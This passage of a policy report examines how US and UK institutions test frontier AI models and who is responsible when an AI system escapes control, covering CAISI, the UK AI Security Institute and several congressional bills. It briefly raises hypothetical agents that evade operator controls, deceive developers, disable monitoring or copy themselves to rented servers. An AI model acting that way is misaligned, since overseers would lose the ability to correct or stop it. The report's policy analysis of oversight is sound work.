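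In this test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly. News reports, including Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), gave the rounded figure of 96 per cent, but this is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on what share of the prompts are harmful. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a classifier that never flagged anything would label 99.9 per cent of prompts correctly while missing every harmful one.

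The published figures imply that about 73 per cent of the 300 test prompts were harmful. The classifier mislabelled 3.8 per cent of all prompts, and every error was a missed harmful prompt. Those errors made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts. Even if a classifier makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts, its true rate of wrongly flagging harmless conversations could be nearly 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

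Even a low rate of false alarms matters a lot in ordinary use, because few people who mention nuclear weapons want to build one. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are dangerous, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the dangerous conversations but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. The 1 per cent rate is an assumption, but there were too few invented prompts to rule it out.

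When Anthropic deployed the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, identified most or all of these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That was a fair blind test, although the red-teamers were writing deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful weapons scientist would avoid.

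Anthropic published no rates for real traffic, so its claim that the classifier works well there rests on its own judgement. NNSA cannot easily check the claim without seeing users' conversations. Still, the project produced a working safeguard from knowledge that neither organisation could have used alone. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but adoption was voluntary.

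### What survived the change of president

Republicans called Biden's executive order dangerous in their 2024 platform and promised to repeal it. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. This ended the instruction behind Commerce's reporting rule, though a later president could give the instruction again because the Defense Production Act was still law. In the meantime, the government depended even more on voluntary testing to learn about unreleased models.

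AISI survived because the order had not created it. The October 2024 memorandum also remained formally binding. Trump did not replace it for more than sixteen months, by which time all its testing deadlines had passed. It is hard to tell how seriously agencies took the deadlines, because most of the required products were capabilities, classified plans or reports to the president, which the public would not have seen.

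In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, re-established AISI as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it as the companies' main point of contact for testing. He could make this change alone because no statute had created AISI, and he could have closed it for the same reason. He dropped "safety" from the name and added "innovation", in line with the administration's view that the previous government had been too cautious.

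In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with the models' developers and with agencies expert in weapons and cyber attack. It also recommended that CAISI examine Chinese models, including for security weaknesses and censorship. The first task was close to the one Biden had given AISI. Although Trump had campaigned against Biden's policy, much of the division of labour therefore survived, probably because Republicans also worried about terrorists and China, and because voluntary testing imposed no rules on companies.

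The plan did less to address loss of control, since its evaluation task concentrated on weapons and cyber attack. It also recommended that NIST's consortium develop measurement science that would promote AI. In May 2026, NIST carried this out by renaming the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and inviting new members. FedScoop reports that the consortium now has six task groups. None has loss of control in its title, but one is on chemical and biological security and another is on risks and impacts.

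### A separate system for cyber risks

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that gave part of the testing to other agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" but sets up a way for the government to examine models before release. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to create classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

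The same three agencies had to design a voluntary process for developers to deal with the government before releasing such a model. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 August. Developers would offer access up to 30 days before release, according to Voxlogue's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Creating Frontier Model Framework and Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. They would face no penalty under the order for refusing, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order disclaims any authority to create a licence or a requirement for prior approval.

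Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's "first direct engagement" with testing frontier models before release, though CAISI had been doing such tests for months. The order was new in that the president had set up a system for one risk and put three other agencies in charge of it. Including the Treasury makes sense for cyber attacks, since banks are an obvious target, but the Treasury would have little to contribute on pathogens.

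Three days later, Trump replaced the 2024 memorandum with a new directive that also rescinded the memorandum's associated guidance, Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. The new directive's four themes concern how security agencies adopt AI, adapt it, make sure it works and account for its use. It requires the agencies' systems to be "steerable and controllable". This requirement addresses loss of control, but it covers AI that the government uses rather than the testing of companies' models before public release.

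CAISI could carry on because Lutnick had separately given it the job, and NNSA still had the Energy Department's general responsibility for nuclear security. But a presidential order now backed the cyber tests, while CAISI's work on biological weapons and autonomy depended more on a cabinet secretary and a set of policy recommendations.

### CAISI in 2026

By some measures CAISI was doing well in spring 2026. On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the secretary's instructions and the Action Plan. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

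Access to models without safeguards is important because it lets testers measure both how well the safeguards work and what the model can do without them. If a model with safeguards refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns that the refusal works but not whether the model could give a correct explanation. Someone who gets around the refusal, or steals the weights and removes it with further training, would have access to whatever the model can provide.

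CAISI's own organisation was much less stable. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November 2026, reports that a CAISI director was hired and fired within days in April. His replacement, presumably Chris Fall, whom NIST quoted as director in May, resigned after a few months. NIST's head then also became acting director of CAISI, which still had no permanent leader in early November. Other staff had also left.

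CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. That is a small budget for an office that has to keep pace with several of the richest technology companies in the world. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. A developer may want a capable tester for public-spirited reasons, or because a federal office's approval helps the developer's reputation.

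CAISI also lacks a statute, although a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 to provide one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its official name changed again that autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects on NASA.

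According to AP, CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely particular systems performed. On 16 October 2026, however, it issued guidance with the NSA and CISA on how to prepare for and respond to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists ten practices, all voluntary.

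This guidance deals with loss of control more directly than the 2024 memorandum did. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and gets past its operator's controls. The definition excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions. The guidance tells companies to expect agents to find and exploit security gaps often, and to start a training run only when their leaders find its risks acceptable.

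CAISI can now advise a developer on what to do about a model that evades its operators, which no federal office could do in 2021, but it cannot require the developer to follow the advice. It is also unclear how independent its advice will be. Two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and the added attention and money would make it harder for CAISI to resist interference.

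### Access by consent

Supporters of the voluntary system can point to the access and help companies have given testers. A law could force a developer to provide a model, but could less easily force its engineers to explain how the model works, remove its safeguards and help a tester get the best performance from it. NNSA and Anthropic needed more than a year of cooperation to build their classifier. The voluntary tests have also outlasted the compulsory reporting rule, which was in force for less than fifteen months before Trump revoked the order behind it. The tests continued under both presidents and expanded to more companies.

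However, CAISI is in a weak position when the results are bad, because it needs developers' permission to test their models and cannot delay a release. A developer can stop offering models if it finds the tests slow or embarrassing. CAISI's staff may also hesitate to publish a harsh report about a company whose next model they hope to see, although nobody has shown that this is why the reports stopped.

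The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by firms they have chosen. CAISI also evaluates models, so "entirely" is too strong, but if CAISI does not publish its evaluations, the public still has to rely on the companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told AP that such consequential decisions should be explained in public, but "that's not happening".

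Developers have also begun to hire outside evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked AP what role this leaves for government testing. One plausible answer is that only the government can contribute classified knowledge of weapons, which is a strong reason to keep CAISI and NNSA involved in testing for weaponisation risk. This reason applies less to testing for loss of control, because the companies probably know more than any federal agency about how their systems misbehave. The government's main advantage there would be its independence from the companies.

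Testing for loss of control is also technically harder. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can do something dangerous on the way to the right result, so a tester has to examine every step. There is no standard method for this yet. A test shortly before release also comes too late if a system escapes during training, when the developer may not yet have offered the model to CAISI.

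## Britain's choice of a new body, 2023 to 2026

Britain gave the testing of AI models to a new body, which has more money than CAISI but depends just as much on companies' consent. It already had a general rule for deciding which department is responsible for a danger. That rule worked well for weapons but left it unclear who would deal with an AI system that resists its operators.

### The lead-department rule

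The British government names a lead department for each serious risk it recognises. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) explains that the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, chooses the lead department. It usually picks the one already in charge of policy on the subject. For example, the Treasury leads on disruption to financial services. The lead department must watch for the risk, assess it, try to prevent it, and plan for it, as well as coordinate the response and recovery. Other departments do much of the work, but the lead department's minister answers to Parliament for how that department does its part.

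The 2023 list covers 46 types of emergency, from drought to dam failures. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, leads on most chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, so a company whose model helped with a chemical weapon would have had an obvious department to call. No published entry covers an AI system that escapes its operators, although the government left a few risks off the list for security reasons.

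If an emergency has no clear lead department, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on which one should lead and coordinates the response in the meantime. This prevents officials from endlessly referring an emergency to one another, as American officials did with the Harrises' warnings. But the Harrises were warning about something that had not happened yet, and British departments look for new risks only "within the areas of responsibility assigned to them". A danger outside every department's area could therefore be left with no department responsible for it in Britain too.

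### AI on the risk registers

The government assesses the most serious risks in a classified document and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) explains that a lead department is responsible for each risk, judges how likely it is over the next two to five years and helps describe a reasonable worst case for planners.

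In 2025 the government classed AI as a chronic risk, one that does its damage gradually, and gave it an entry in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. That classification makes sense for job losses or the slow spread of false information, but it fits loss of control less well, because a system could escape within hours.

In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, was asked whether the next national risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. He made no commitment, but said the technology department's own AI risk register already included them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The national register gained seven risks that July, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water systems and police systems, failures of digital services, and interference in elections (Defence Online, 2026). An escaped AI system could cause several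 of these, but such entries do not establish who should deal with the system itself.

By November 2023, the technology department had also set up a Central AI Risk Function. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to send this team their logs of AI risks, which help it choose the risks most worth analysing and treating. The team presumably also kept the AI risk register that Jarvis mentioned. It had authority to study, and perhaps to coordinate, but its published role gave it no power to test models or give companies orders.

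Another question in February 2026 was about how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the reply from Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister. He said the UK institute was studying how AI might evade human control, and mentioned a fund of up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow human goals. He did not say which department would lead in an emergency, so loss of control was on a register but had no publicly named lead.

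### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's government took up AI risk in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In April it announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models, and in May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. He reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary and brought AI researchers into government.

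Kingdon's policy window is much easier to see here than in the State Department's case. Sunak acted when the public was already paying attention, and he had a deadline because he had decided to host an international summit on AI safety that autumn.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reports that the new body kept the safety research and model testing. The technology department kept the taskforce's other jobs of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. The institute's purpose was to "prevent surprise from unexpected advances", as quoted in PublicTechnology's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*.

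This gave the institute the kind of distinct job that Wilson thought agency heads want. It had no older mission to protect and could study loss of control from the start. Ministers created it without a statute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was a command paper, which ministers present to Parliament and which creates no legal powers.

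### Security comes first

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

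The change brought in departments with their own experts. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, would help assess the risks of frontier models. The institute would also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre.

Kyle said the institute's work would not change under the new name. Narayan's answer a year later supports this, since it described research on systems that evade human control. An outsider could still have concluded that the institute would no longer work on loss of control, because all the examples given for the new name involved people misusing AI. The name probably made the institute easier to defend to ministers who cared more about terrorists and criminals than about misbehaving software.

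### The British and American routes compared

The British and American governments announced their institutes in the same week, but Britain's opened with staff who had already spent months on the work. Britain went from funding a taskforce to opening its institute in about seven months. Gladstone needed more than two years to go from finding an interested team at the State Department to delivering a plan, and no new office followed directly from it. This comparison exaggerates Britain's speed, because the Harrises started before ChatGPT made the subject popular.

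The gap in resources has lasted longer. The UK's AI Security Institute says it had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It receives about $80 million a year, judging by AP's comparison with CAISI's $10 million. The institute also says it can direct more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Money helps a testing body hire people whom AI companies also want, and a prime minister's early support probably made the funding easier to get.

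Like CAISI, the UK institute has no legal power to demand a model or to order anyone to switch one off. Its access also depends on the American government. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. That month, the institute said Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

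By 12 October British testers were working on the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan said he was confident this would continue, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Unlike the British testers, CAISI does not need a foreign government to tolerate its agreements with companies.

The American system may be stronger only in its links to weapons experts. The 2024 memorandum specified which agency would test for each kind of weapon, and the Energy Department's nuclear specialists spent a year testing Claude. The UK institute has partnerships with the defence laboratory and the Home Office, which is useful because the Home Office already leads on most CBRN attacks. But much less is public about who tests what. Britain may divide the work just as clearly in classified documents, but outsiders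 cannot check.

### The institute moves to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the technology department on his first day. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), announced that the UK institute and responsibility for AI strategy would move to the Cabinet Office, and that a new AI Taskforce would work at the centre of government. It does not mention the Central AI Risk Function. According to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, AI regulation went to the enlarged business department, which put the people who write rules for AI in a different department from the people who test it.

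Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Narayan was promoted to attend cabinet and given a post in both departments, which may reduce the separation. Hogarth, still the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake". Their worry is reasonable because the institute's main asset is its staff. Like CAISI, the institute had no statute protecting it from such a change.

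However, the Cabinet Office also decides which department leads on a risk. If an AI system escaped and nobody knew which department should respond, the officials advising the prime minister would now have the government's best AI experts in their own department.

### One regulator or many

Narayan told the House of Commons in March 2026 that the government would legislate on AI "where needed", if there was evidence of serious gaps. In the meantime, existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 regulators have responsibilities for AI and none is dedicated to it. This is the shared regulatory space that Freeman and Rossi describe. It needs money and closer cooperation, and the regulators asked MPs for both.

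Lord Harper, a Conservative peer and former minister, defended this approach in a debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to adopt common principles, balanced against their duties to support growth and innovation. His argument is strong for most uses of AI, because a financial regulator understands lending and a medical regulator understands diagnosis. It is weaker for a general-purpose model still in training, which may not yet have any use that those regulators oversee.

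In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. In its inquiry, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the committee had asked what rules were needed to protect people's rights in the development and use of AI, so its scope was much wider than frontier models. MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026) reports a similar proposal that month from the Open Rights Group, which wanted a watchdog that could block the use of AI systems and require audits.

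On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a proposal closer to the problem of loss of control. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the UK institute but finds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. Under the proposal, as summarised in the Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could pause dangerous training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service.

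Companies will probably share more with a tester that cannot punish them, which is a good reason to keep the institute separate from the regulator. But they might still share less if the institute passed its findings to the regulator.

A British power to halt training would also not apply to most frontier models because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese companies develop most of them outside British jurisdiction. A power over releases would reach more companies, since many want British customers, but it would do little about model weights already published.

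### The government's position in December 2026

The government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by early December, and the UK institute still had no statutory basis. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. It was a private member's bill without government backing, and such bills rarely become law.

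Ministers preferred to add to an existing cyber security bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Narayan promised amendments in October that would help protect organisations from loss-of-control risks and cover the reporting of serious incidents. He also said the culture department, the National Cyber Security Centre and the UK institute would develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, but the article does not specify which would lead. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that the reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential services that suffer an attack.

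On 30 November the government published a letter from the UK institute to Burnham. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relies on Politico's account, the institute warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods could control much more powerful systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that Burnham asked companies to be transparent, offered them the institute's help with independent testing and called for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair and can use to decide which department leads on loss of control.

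## Bills to name one responsible office, 2023 to 2026

A British prime minister can choose a lead department for loss of control over AI without asking Parliament, but an American office needs Congress to give it new powers over AI companies. Between 2023 and 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed several offices for the task. By November 2026, the only proposal they had enacted was one for a study committee in the Defense Department.

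### A licensing body without a bill

In September 2023 the leaders of the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for an AI law. Their first proposal was an independent body to license and audit AI developers. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists other aims, including liability for harms such as deepfakes, limits on exports to adversaries and protection for children. The framework would also have let private citizens sue AI companies over breaches of privacy or civil rights, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*.

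The framework therefore covered far more than weaponisation or loss of control. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). In 2025, he and Hawley introduced a bill on testing advanced AI that left licensing for further study.

### Four possible homes

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) proposed a narrower plan. It covered only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold in Biden's executive order. The plan, set out in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), would require a developer to notify the government before training such a model and get a licence before releasing it. A low-risk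 model could get a licence for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

The senators suggested that a new interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency could issue the licences, but they did not choose among them. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Jack Reed (2024), they described their proposal as an attempt to start a dialogue.

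The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about loss of control of AI, replied in May with *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). MIRI praised the framework but asked the senators to include AI systems that are hard to control, since these could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well.

The senators did not take this advice. In December 2024, they and the Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The only risks the office could have required developers to test for with its evaluation were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would also have studied "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every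 two years, which could have included loss of control, but it could only have reported its findings to Congress.

The bill also gave the office a veto in place of the licence, which would have kept a model off the market until the government approved it. A developer would run the office's evaluation and submit the results, and the office would have 90 days to complete any review it chose to start. It could then prohibit the release if the model posed risks that the developer had not sufficiently reduced. Because the government had to act to stop a release, an office with too few staff might have let dangerous models through.

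The bill would have required eight other agencies to lend the office at least one employee each for a year or more. They included Energy, Homeland Security and the National Security Agency (NSA), but not the State Department. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee two weeks before that Congress ended and expired there. Its sponsor, Romney, was retiring.

### A testing programme in Energy

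In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed making the Energy Department responsible instead. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require the department to set up a testing programme within 90 days. It used the same computing threshold as the Commerce bill but differed on almost everything else.

| | Commerce bill, 2024 | Energy bill, 2025 |
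|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | CBRN and cyber threats | Loss of control, scheming by AI systems, weaponisation, threats to infrastructure, and harm to civil liberties, competition and jobs |
| Who tests | The developer, using the office's evaluation | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible |
| What the developer must provide | Test results and anything else needed for a review | On request, code, training data, weights and details of training |
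| Grounds for blocking a release | Risks the developer has not sufficiently reduced | The developer's refusal to take part |
| Penalties | Fines of up to $1 million a day; up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | Fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Funding authorised | $50 million | None |
| End date | None | Seven years after enactment, unless renewed |

Neither bill would have let an office block a model's release because the model resisted its operators. The Commerce office could have prohibited a release on other grounds. The Energy Department could have discovered that a model deceived its developers and disabled its monitoring, but a developer that cooperated with the tests could still have released the model.

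The Energy bill would still have helped with the model that copied itself to rented servers. The department could have demanded the model's weights and training details and tried to find out why it escaped, but it could not have ordered anyone to shut the model down.

The bill defined a loss-of-control scenario very broadly, including any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by the people who designed or ran it. Read literally, the definition would cover a bank's customer-service chatbot that writes a poem on request. The department would have had to decide which incidents deserved attention, and a narrower definition would have made that easier.

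Hawley argued for the bill by saying that AI's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). *Review* (2025), a post on the security regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, replied that compulsory disclosure backed by fines was regulation in practice and would certainly lead to more regulation. It also noted that the bill provided no new money.

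That prediction is plausible, since the bill asked for a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The plan had to recommend licensing requirements and any needed changes to federal oversight, such as a new office or agency. The department also had to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". Hawley and Blumenthal were asking for a study of who should be responsible, as the State Department's bureau had when it commissioned Gladstone, but their study would have had data from compulsory tests. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill-tracking page, still showed no further action in June 2026.

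### The committee that Congress enacted

The proposal that succeeded was much less ambitious. A July 2025 Senate bill proposed a Defense Department steering committee on artificial general intelligence, chaired jointly by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to Congress Docket. Negotiators put a version of it into the annual defence authorisation act that December, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The act became law on 18 December.

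AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists the committee's main duties. The department had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, and it must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Its members must forecast how AI will develop, assess what adversaries are doing and write policies to reduce the risks. Lawfare points out that the act does not define artificial general intelligence, so the members will have to decide which future systems to plan for.

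The committee has authority to study AI and shape the Defense Department's own policy, but none over AI companies. That limit probably helped the provision pass, as did its place in a bill that Congress passes every year. The same act required the department to form a team to assess the AI models it buys and develops, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

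The previous year's defence act had given a statutory basis to the NSA's AI Security Center, the office Biden chose for classified cyber tests. CAISI still had no statutory basis, although it had to test for a much wider range of risks.

### A statute for CAISI

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, announced in January 2026 that he would introduce a bill to put CAISI into law. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that a House task force he helped lead in the previous Congress had recommended this. In June, he and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of nearly 270 pages called the Great American AI Act.

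According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, ten times what it was receiving. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI would have continued to evaluate models and write voluntary guidelines, and that the Secretary of Commerce would have appointed its director.

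The draft also gave CAISI a role in mandatory oversight. Large developers would have had to report serious safety incidents and hire an independent auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditors would have reported to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* puts the penalty at $1 million per violation.

The strongest opposition was to the draft's proposed three-year override of state laws on how developers build models, including safety laws in California and New York. Liz Shuler, president of the labour federation AFL-CIO, and Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that states should keep the power to make such laws. Carson argued that states had protected people while Congress stalled. Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the draft, answered that a patchwork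 of fifty state laws could make America fall behind China.

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. Over the summer, the House Science Committee approved eleven bills that contain most of the package. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

The sponsors put the safety rules for large developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and to the Science Committee for the parts in its field. Companies would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a December vote on a combined package. Any bill that does not pass before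 this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Arguments for and against each home

The Department of Energy is the easiest choice to defend for weaponisation risk. The four senators pointed to its national laboratories, powerful computers and experience with nuclear secrets. The department's year of testing Anthropic's model Claude later supported their case. This experience would help less with the risk of losing control of AI.

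The department also wants to build AI. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) describes a 2024 bill that would have given it $2.4 billion a year for five years to develop AI models and evaluate the risks of AI. A department doing both jobs would have a reason to judge its own technology safe. Congress faced this problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, one of the department's predecessors, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Supporters of choosing the department can reply that people who build AI understand it better than people who only inspect it, and that Hawley's bill gave the final decisions to Congress.

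Commerce already works with the companies. The four senators noted that it could also use NIST, which measures technology, and its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses it. ControlAI, the campaign group behind Britain's superintelligence bill, also wants Congress to put the American institute into law, but as an independent regulator outside Commerce.

ControlAI has a good reason to want the office outside the Commerce Department. Commerce exists largely to help American business, and a secretary who promotes exports may not welcome a finding that a leading American model is unsafe. The 2024 bill partly guarded against this by requiring the office's head to have national security experience and Senate confirmation. But a company that the office stopped from releasing a model could have appealed to the Commerce Secretary.

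Obernolte and Trahan would leave much of the checking to private auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom (2026), argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and that competing auditors will keep improving their methods. The government could revoke an auditor's licence if its work was poor. However, each developer would hire its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix safety problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

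A new agency would avoid the conflicts of interest in Energy and Commerce. The four senators argued for one on the grounds that frontier models pose new risks that "do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions". The executive director of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new body to license AI and check how people use it. Gladstone also proposed a new agency, but expected it to take four years or more. An existing department could start sooner. Hawley's bill gave Energy 90 days, and the 2024 bill gave Commerce 180 days to open its office.

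A new agency could also be captured, meaning that it would come to serve the companies it regulates. An agency that oversees only a few AI developers would probably hire many of its experts from them, and the largest companies could press it for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Senator Cruz had made a similar complaint about the influence of large AI companies on Biden's policy. But CAISI already depends on the same companies for access to models, and an agency that could compel them would at least not need their goodwill to do its work. This argument for a new agency is strongest for loss of control, because no existing department has much of a head start on it.

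The senators' interagency body would have brought experts together while they stayed at their own agencies. The senators modeled it on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. An executive order created that committee in 1975, and Congress later gave it a basis in law.

A White House coordinator can start even faster, as Trump showed when he announced his Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, in October 2026. But Biden's AI Council lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order that created it. Congress could protect the coordinator's office by statute, although a president who did not want it could still ignore its advice.

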